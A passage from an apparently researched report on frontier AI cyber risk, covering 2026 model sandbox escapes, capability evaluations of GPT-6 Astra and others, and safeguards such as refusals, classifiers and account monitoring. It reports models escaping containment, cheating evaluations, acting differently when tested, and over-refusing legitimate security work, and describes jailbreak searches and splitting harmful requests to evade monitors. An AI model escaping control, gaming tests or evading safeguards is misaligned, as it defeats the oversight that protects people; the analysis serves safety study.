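Many security specialists don't think the 2026 incidents show that models crossed a dangerous threshold. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, attributes the attack on Hugging Face to "incompetence on both sides" and considers it tedious, amateurish automation. He says engineers routinely isolate risky software. He helped design a system that lets Britain's health service work on confidential data behind two firewalls,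 and the country's financial regulator has long run trading algorithms in a sandbox.

Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, is more alarmed but gives a similar diagnosis. He says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that OpenAI had detected two earlier escapes inside its own systems and thought it had fixed the problem. He says the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic measures to prevent it.

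If they are right, the immediate remedy is better engineering, which a company can start on before anyone agrees what "Critical" means. But whether a sandbox is adequate depends on the model inside it. A sandbox that holds a model barely able to complete beginners' exercises may not hold one that can chain exploits together. The OpenAI framework links containment to capability by requiring protection against the model itself at the High level. Weak isolation and increased capability can both contribute to the same escape, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

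### What the critics say now

Kapoor and Narayanan have been the most open about changing their views. In September 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* listed their mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly models could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are.

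They now call cyberattack an urgent risk and think it plausible that agents will give attackers the advantage. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to "pace the frontier". They have more confidence in control (measures outside the model, such as isolation and monitoring) than in further work on aligning the model. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but developers will need better ones as models improve.

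That brings them closer to the supporters of thresholds than they were in May, since precautions can keep pace with capability only if someone measures it. They still prefer to address specific risks. They also believe events support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, has begun to question his position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he describes October's wave of serious flaws as the moment AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also finds some reassurance in the effort to repair them, and says the strain on emergency response teams "seems like the system working".

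## Can anyone tell when a model has crossed a threshold?

Company frameworks, vetted access and Amodei's proposed law all depend on someone noticing that a model has reached a given level. No test shows this directly. A developer tests the model on tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and people then judge from the results whether it could do the dangerous ones too. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical illustrates this process and how much of it outsiders have to take on trust.

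### From a test score to a decision

Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they want and which steps they would find hardest. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for the steps where a model's help would matter most, and to consider linking each threat to particular tests. For example, if attackers struggle mainly to turn known flaws into working exploits, the developer needs a test of exploit writing.

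The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that are marked automatically. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack made up of many steps. In an expert trial, specialists have the model try to break into a real product. The more realistic tests take more time and money, so they produce fewer results.

Somebody must also decide what score is worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company does this in biology. On one virology test, 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's "indicative threshold" is its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, about 31%. Astra scored 55.8%. For several newer tests, OpenAI relied mostly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting a threshold was difficult.

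The system card gives no such scores for the cyber tests. Outsiders can see only that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged the results against the loosely worded Critical threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still an open question how much evidence a developer needs before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The evidence on Astra

When OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities, it had only a few days of test results and some expert assessments. That statement was much weaker than the rating of 1 September, which followed more tests.

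One of these was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the official fix, and working copies of V8 from before and after the fix. Scoring has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making V8 run any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last milestone in any of five attempts gets full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

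OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ExploitBench. The system card is more cautious, because Astra's training text may have described the software flaws used in the benchmark. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw the task was about, then recalled a different published flaw, used it to take control, and still earned full marks. Recalling published flaws would help an attacker whose victim runs old software, but it is poor evidence that a model can break into software with no published flaws.

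OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's drop from 100% does not show how much the leak had inflated its first score, because the newer flaws may be harder and the new score counts only complete successes. But Astra scored more than three times as high as its predecessor on flaws it could not have memorised. It also found and exploited two zero-days that OpenAI had not meant to include in the test.

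The expert trials come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 assistant agents. The specialists could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or warn the model about dead ends.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control.

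These trials are strong evidence that Astra could build zero-day exploits for two hardened products, but weaker evidence that it could do so for many. The system card doesn't report how many products the specialists tried or how many attempts failed. Success on two of two products would suggest a much broader skill than success on two of twenty.

Another internal test, with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses inside its own systems, offers some evidence of breadth. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. But OpenAI does not rely on this software alone to contain its models, so breaking it is easier than breaking the whole defence.

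### What outsiders checked

The main outside check came from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
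| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so people are evidently not very good at predicting what will be difficult for a model. Astra's successes included a zero-day in a common database system that let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server.

However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

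This doesn't refute OpenAI's rating. OpenAI gave the model web access and 41 hours to work on the browser, while Irregular tested it without the public internet, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened". But outsiders have confirmed only that Astra's skill rose sharply. None has publicly confirmed the two attacks that best fit the definition of Critical. The makers of the browser and the operating system could, since OpenAI reported the flaws to them, but OpenAI is withholding the products' names while some systems may remain unpatched. AISI's results in the system card don't confirm the attacks either, because they concern how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning.

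### How little ten runs settle

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

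It is tempting to conclude that the newer version was twice as good. A 95% interval shows how uncertain that is, by giving the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, a standard formula is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

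| Model | Attacks completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The first two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version is probably better, since it also became the first model to finish AISI's second range, but their success counts alone aren't enough to show this.

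If a threshold depends only on whether a model *can* do something, one success may be enough to show that the model has crossed it. But the success rate matters for judging how dangerous the ability is. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 44% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 11%, and a 99% chance if it is 60%. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, AISI would need nearly 100 runs. At its limit of 100 million tokens per run, that could take almost 10 billion tokens for one model on one network.

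Failures also need cautious interpretation. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, but if those were a random sample of equally hard problems, the result would be compatible with a model that solves up to 35% of such problems.

### Scores that are too low or too high

A test stops being useful when models solve nearly all of it. OpenAI retired the two benchmarks it had used to assess High ability in cybersecurity because newer models had reached the top of the scoring range. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the skill the test requires, but not how much more it has.

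METR's best-known measure has this problem. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its 2026 estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. The tasks could not reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a true horizon of 200.

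AISI has a similar suite of shorter hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it admits leads it to underestimate what models can do.

Under-elicitation means that a test fails to draw out a model's full ability. GPT-5.5, for example, fell short on one of the six long tasks under the token limit, but solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. On the cyber range, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. A criminal group or a government could use more tokens than that, and could also use better tools or retrain a stolen model. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

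Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, models had to pick which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. Some early versions worked out that there was only one because a setting in the test software had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has since retired that test.

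### Practice networks without defenders

Most sizable companies have people or software watching for intruders. AISI's ranges had neither, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. The ranges still lacked active defenders in July, though AISI is developing tests that include them.

Evading detection is a separate skill from breaking into a network. On Irregular's shorter exercises, Astra succeeded in every attempt at exploiting flaws and attacking simulated networks, but it succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A model could therefore get much better at breaking into an undefended network without getting much better at staying hidden in a real one.

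According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics also argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* likewise reports that the two models' scores on AISI's isolated tasks differed by less than the margin of error. The absence of a catastrophe is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of damage. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the skill, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and attackers may take months to adopt a new tool.

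### Acting before the evidence is complete

One response to this uncertainty is to treat a model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't. OpenAI did this with Astra on 7 August, and its later evidence supported the decision, since it went on to rate the model Critical. If it had waited for the expert trials, it would have run Astra under weaker security for more of August.

Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Suppose *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* is the cost of missing a real danger and *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Precaution has the lower expected cost when

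*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a needless delay would cost $200 million and a missed danger $10 billion, the company should act once *p* exceeds about 2%. At that level, 49 alarms in 50 would be false. Acting on them would still be worthwhile, but the company would have to justify many delays that proved unnecessary. It would also be tempted to wait for a higher *p*, because it would bear most of the cost of a delay, while other people would bear most of the damage from a missed danger. If it counted only a tenth of that damage, it would not act until *p* reached about 17%.

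False alarms also hurt customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A precaution can also last a long time. OpenAI's first High rating in biology, in July 2025, and Astra's, in September 2026, were both precautionary. Between the two ratings, the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025.

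Precautionary ratings also become less informative as models reach the maximum scores on tests. A benchmark on which every new model scores 100% can't rule out dangerous capabilities, so a strict precautionary rule would eventually put every new model in the top category. The developer would avoid underrating a dangerous model, but the rating would no longer help anyone distinguish dangerous models from merely good ones.

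### Turning test results into probabilities

The alternative is to estimate the risk explicitly. Jackson and colleagues object that company thresholds treat danger as yes-or-no. In January 2026 they proposed using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects another. When new evidence changes the probability at one node, the calculation updates the others.

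For phishing, for example, a network might connect a model's writing skill and a company's email filter to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system, which matched human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An AI filter in the same study caught 97.25% of phishing messages.

Suppose evaluators have a new model and give it a 50% chance of writing at expert level. If it does, 54% of the people who receive its messages will click; if not, 12% will. The evaluators test it on ten volunteers and four of them click. This result is about 8.4 times as likely if the model is an expert:

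(0.54⁴ × 0.46⁶) / (0.12⁴ × 0.88⁶) ≈ 8.4

The odds of expert skill therefore rise from 1:1 to 8.4:1, or from a probability of 50% to 89%. Suppose also that 30% of employers use the AI filter and that the authorities have set a threshold at a 30% chance that any given message gets a click.

| | Before the test | After the test | After the test, if more employers use the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model writes at expert level | 50% | 89% | 89% |
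| Employers with the filter | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that a message gets a click | 23% | 35% | 21% |

The test raises the risk above the threshold, and wider use of the filter brings it back below, although the model has not changed. A capability threshold would reflect the first change but not the second. Officials can also use the network to decide where to put their effort, by altering each number in turn to see which has the largest effect on the risk.

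The method still requires judgement. An evaluator who initially gave the model a 10% chance of expert skill, instead of 50%, would raise that to 48% after the same test and put the chance of a click at 23%, which would leave the model below the threshold. But the two evaluators could see exactly where they disagreed, and more data would bring their estimates closer together. If 40 of 100 volunteers clicked, both would be over 99% sure that the model was closer to an expert than to an ordinary phisher.

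Nobody has data like click rates for estimating the risk of a catastrophic attack on a power grid. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts often disagree and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. There is no standard method for turning a benchmark score into a probability, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. For now, a network is better suited to common crimes with good records than to the rare disasters that the Critical threshold is meant to cover.

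A developer that has to decide within days therefore has little choice but to impose restrictions as a precaution. While they are in place, it could build a risk model to decide whether to keep them.

### What would let outsiders check a rating

A rating would be much easier to check if the developer set the terms of the test before running it. OpenAI could announce that it will try a new model on 20 named types of hardened product, with a set number of hours, tools and attempts for each, and say how many successes would make the model Critical. If the model succeeded on eight of the 20, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar products would be 22% to 61%. If it were tested on only two and succeeded on both, the same formula would give a lower bound of 34%.

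OpenAI once came closer to such a standard. Jackson and colleagues report that its 2023 trial framework suggested a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks. They do not know why OpenAI later dropped this measure.

The developer would also have to publish failed attempts. Readers need to know how many targets the testers tried, how much computing power each attempt used and every instruction a person gave during the test. Without these details, they cannot tell a reliable skill from the best result of many attempts.

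An independent tester should then repeat part of the work on targets the developer has not seen. The tester would need at least as much computing power as the developer used, the right to publish any disagreement, and access to the model without its safeguards, since a refusal can look like a lack of skill.

An exploit has to stay secret until the software's owners have fixed the flaw, but the test result can still be checked. On the day of the test, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the exploit, which is a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. Meanwhile, the software's owners could confirm that the flaw was real and that they hadn't known about it.

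That would establish what the model did, but not whether it was enough to cross the threshold. To establish that, the safety committee would have to publish its reasoning, including any dissent, and say what result would have led it to keep Astra at the lower rating, High. OpenAI has not said what that result would have been.

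## Can safeguards stop dangerous uses and leave ordinary ones?

A developer who decides that a model has crossed a threshold has to block dangerous uses of a skill that many people also need for ordinary work. Current safeguards do this fairly well for biological weapons. For hacking, they can stop many plainly malicious requests, but they also block much legitimate work unless the developer knows who is asking.

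### What the model cannot see

An honest person and a criminal could send each of the requests below in exactly the same words.

| Request | Honest sender | Malicious sender | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weak points in this login code | The programmer who maintains it | Someone who stole a copy | Who owns the code |
| Write a program that proves this server's flaw is usable | A tester whom the owner hired | An intruder | Whether the owner agreed |
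| Explain why this virus keeps dying in the laboratory | A vaccine researcher | Someone trying to make a weapon | What the sender will do with the virus |

The model cannot observe any of the facts in the last column, and the sender can lie about them, for example by typing "this is my server" about someone else's. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of companies' safeguards by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question if the sender leaves out the purpose. A model that relies on stated intent will therefore mostly stop people who disclose a harmful purpose.

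Some requests have almost no legitimate use, whoever sends them. Timm and colleagues asked specialists to identify technical requests of this kind. The specialists largely agreed about biology and hacking, but less about chemistry and explosives, where schools and factories use many of the same procedures. A safeguard can block the clear cases with little effect on legitimate users. The hard cases are requests like those in the table.

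An attacker can also divide a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. For example, a thief might want the customer records of a company that uses a particular file server. He asks a model how the server reads uploaded files, and the next day he asks why a certain file makes it crash. He uses a second account to request a program that sends files to a list of addresses, and a third to request one that compresses a database and copies it elsewhere. Programmers ask for such things every day, and no single conversation contains the whole plan. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra covers users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

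### Leaving the knowledge out

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. The developer uses a classifier to remove text about dangerous subjects, then trains the model on the rest. Because the model never learns the removed material properly, this protection can still work even if someone steals the parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested data filtering on medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve the neighbouring subject, biology. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing whole medical documents from the training data for some and only the medical tokens for others. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. With token filtering, it did only as well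 as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth.

Token filtering works better because it can remove one dangerous passage from an otherwise harmless article, while a document filter must keep or remove the whole article. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests in biology and other subjects. The effect was also stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than those tested. The exact figure of 7,000 deserves some caution because the tested models spanned about two orders of magnitude in computing power. A gap of nearly four orders presumably comes from extending the trend beyond the smallest model.

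One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Earlier studies of toxic language found some evidence for this. But Rathi and Radford found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

An attacker who has the parameters can try to restore the knowledge by training the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a filtered model of 6.9 billion parameters against up to 10,000 steps of such training, on 305 million tokens. According to Rathi and Radford, filtering was ten times as robust as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But by the usual formula, the attack took only about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the EU's threshold, and a government with a stolen model could use much more compute.

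The attacker also needs suitable data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, whose dual-use abilities improved in some cases after further training on viral genomes that the developers had excluded. The paper therefore measures a filter's durability by the amount of computing needed to recover what the filter removed. This measure is useful for setting a threshold because a developer could compare it with the computing available to a given attacker.

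Filtering training data is more promising for biology than for hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Much of what a weapon-maker would want to know about viruses comes from specialised papers, which a model doesn't need to have read to write contracts or web pages. But a model picks up hacking skill by learning ordinary programming. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra recalled a published exploit. A developer could prevent this kind of recall by deleting every account of an old security flaw from the training data, but the model might still find new flaws by reading code. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove much of the programming data too.

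None of these experiments tried to remove hacking skill, so the conclusion is inferred from how models learn. Claude Mythos Preview is some evidence for it, because the model learned to hack without training on security tasks.

Even in biology, filtering has drawbacks. The International AI Safety Report mentions expense, classification errors and damage to the quality of the data. A filtered model is also less useful to vaccine researchers, and verifying their identity cannot restore knowledge the model never learned. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes another pretraining method that can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability and one without, so a company could offer the first only to users it has vetted.

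### Removing or labelling it afterwards

In unlearning, a developer tries to remove a skill from a model by adjusting its parameters until it does badly on dangerous questions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this also makes the model worse at ordinary science. Dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and lines of reasoning, so the adjustments spread through parameters that serve both.

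Unlearning is also easy to undo. Rathi and Radford report that current methods fail after a few steps of adversarial training, and that their own filter was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. For now, a developer who relies on unlearning risks making the product worse for customers while barely slowing down someone who steals the model.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model instead of removing it. During additional pretraining, the researchers place a marker before each hazardous sentence so that the model can learn both the science and what it must refuse to pass on. This might preserve more useful ability than unlearning. But the knowledge stays in the parameters, so the markers offer little protection once someone else controls the model.

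### Refusals, classifiers and investigations

Most safeguards on today's products leave the model's skills intact and try to control how they are used. The first is training the model to refuse, in which the developer gives it examples of forbidden and permitted requests and rewards it for handling each correctly. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated tasks based on real customer activity to this training, because a model that uses software tools can do harm through what it runs as well as what it writes.

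Classifiers then check the conversation independently. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier first flags text about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model then assesses which rule might apply and blocks the response if the risk is high. Most conversations never reach the slower model, which saves money. For users outside the vetted programmes, the system also blocks some dual-use work that the main model might do, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws.

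For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Certain patterns tend to appear when a model is about to produce harmful content. If an activation classifier detects one, the system pauses the reply for a separate check, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. Timm and colleagues say that such classifiers can be harder to get around than text filters because they use the model's internal representation of its answer. A strangely worded request may get past a text filter but still produce a pattern the classifier detects. But each new model needs its own classifiers.

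Account-level monitoring is the main defence against dangerous projects split into separate requests. If the thief in the earlier example had used one account, a monitor could have connected his questions. OpenAI, for example, looks for repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can respond by watching the account more closely, restricting it further, suggesting that the user apply for vetted access, or banning the account. When a business serves many people through one account, it can attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off everyone else.

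The thief can still spread his questions across several companies, none of which can see the others' records. He can also give the most suspicious step to an open-weight model on his own computer. Account monitoring therefore works best against people who need the strongest model for most of the project.

The last layer is investigation after the event. Accounts that reach a certain level of risk get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person reviews them too. An investigator can end a campaign before its next stage and show engineers which jailbreak the attacker used, but can't take back an exploit the model has already delivered. OpenAI has a separate monitor for actions the model takes without permission.

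### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

OpenAI has published one of the clearest measurements of trained refusals. It collected jailbreaks on several subjects, many of the prompts written by other models, and counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The table's figures come from OpenAI's system card.

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
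| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |

Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison overstates the improvement. OpenAI chose prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so their low scores do not reflect ordinary use. Astra's own score is more convincing because OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether Astra had only learned the habits of the attackers it was trained against.

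Astra did worst on cybersecurity, failing on 8.5% of those prompts, more than three times its failure rate in either biology category. This is consistent with dangerous and ordinary requests being harder to tell apart in software, although the prompts may also differ in difficulty. OpenAI says that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well as dangerous ones.

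A refusal rate describes one attempt, and attackers can try again. As a hypothetical example, suppose each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Refusals protect much better when combined with two other safeguards, even if all three are imperfect. A monitor that catches nine in ten of the harmful answers that get past the refusals would cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts to about 8%. If each blocked attempt also had a 20% chance of ending the account, the chance of at least one success would fall to just under 4%.

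Both calculations make the strong assumption of independence. If Astra always refuses some prompts and always answers others, repeating a prompt ten times gains nothing, and the chance of success stays at 8.5%. An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better than the formula predicts. The layers may also fail together. If a disguise that gets past the model always gets past the monitor, the second layer adds nothing and the chance goes back to 59%. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce this overlap, but has not published a figure for how much remains.

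The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. OpenAI worries less about a single safeguard failure in biology, because it expects a novice to need help repeatedly, with many steps. A person who has to find a new trick for every question will probably give up or lose their account. The most serious threat is therefore a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

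OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 A100 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced successful exploits on its benchmark. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. These results are good evidence that a successful attack now takes real effort, though OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that his team eventually jailbroke every frontier model it tested, but that safeguards had made the work much harder.

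### The same attacks on four companies

OpenAI's figures compare its models with one another, but in July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on four companies' products. They built 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject, such as hacking or biology.

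| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, adds that finding one for hacking alone on Grok 4.5 cost about $24. These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

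The strength of a company's safeguards also varied by subject. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other subjects. The summary says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain". This is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which no expert attack on Grok 4.5 met the 75% standard for biology.

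GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean result in FAR.AI's tests, but in OpenAI's tests it refused only 59% of cyber jailbreaks and hardly any in biology. The prompts were different, and OpenAI tested the model alone, while FAR.AI tested the public service, where classifiers and other protections could also act. The contrast suggests that these outer layers stopped most of the jailbreak attempts in FAR.AI's tests, which supports OpenAI's decision to have several.

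A score of zero also doesn't rule out undiscovered attacks. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends to about 0.4%. FAR.AI's techniques can form over 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could work without contradicting the result. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked, so the counts for the two weaker models are probably too low.

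FAR.AI's tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these can be especially effective against well-defended systems. The tests also covered only conversation, so they provide little evidence about an agent that writes and runs its own exploits. FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a jailbroken model that gives bad advice is less dangerous than its position in the table implies.

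Even with those limits, the comparison shows that much of the weakness is avoidable. FAR.AI says every successful attack belonged to a known class, with defences that other developers already use. The gap between developers also matters to the careful ones, because a criminal whom Claude refuses can try Grok. But the leaderboard doesn't measure whether models still answer ordinary requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first despite being useless to customers.

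### Ten false alarms for every real one

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate classifier, because malicious requests are rare. For example, a hypothetical service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it flags 950 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones.

| | Malicious requests | Honest requests |
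|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 |

More than nine in ten of the blocked requests are legitimate. The developer can demand stronger evidence before blocking, but then more attackers get through. A second, slower check offers a better compromise. If it examines only the flagged requests, clears 90% of the legitimate ones and blocks 95% of the malicious ones, the service blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests instead of 9,990, but lets through about 48 more malicious ones. OpenAI's two-stage monitor uses the same approach.

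An average error rate can also hide which users the errors affect. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests are for honest security work, and 8,000 of the original false alarms fall on them. The company could correctly report that it wrongly blocks only 1% of honest requests, even though it blocks 40% of those from security specialists. A hospital choosing a tool to protect its network therefore learns little from a single figure for all customers.

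Biology has a similar but so far milder trade-off. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces SecureBio's three-tier refusal test, argues that developers can avoid both refusing broad categories of biology and permitting so much that they may help with misuse.

On that test, according to OpenAI, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra therefore stopped about a quarter more of the dangerous requests, but it also wrongly blocked about one harmless request in 21, up from one in 100. Many people would accept that tradeoff when the danger is a pandemic.

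OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and avoids more unnecessary refusals. That may be true of the difficult conversations OpenAI used to support the claim, but it is not true of biology, where OpenAI's own score for answering harmless questions also fell, from 0.989 to 0.978.

### Honest security work that the safeguards block

The safeguards hinder security specialists much more, and these specialists already faced frequent refusals before Astra. OpenAI found that, under its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that required a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and 7.4% of tasks in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test its defences.

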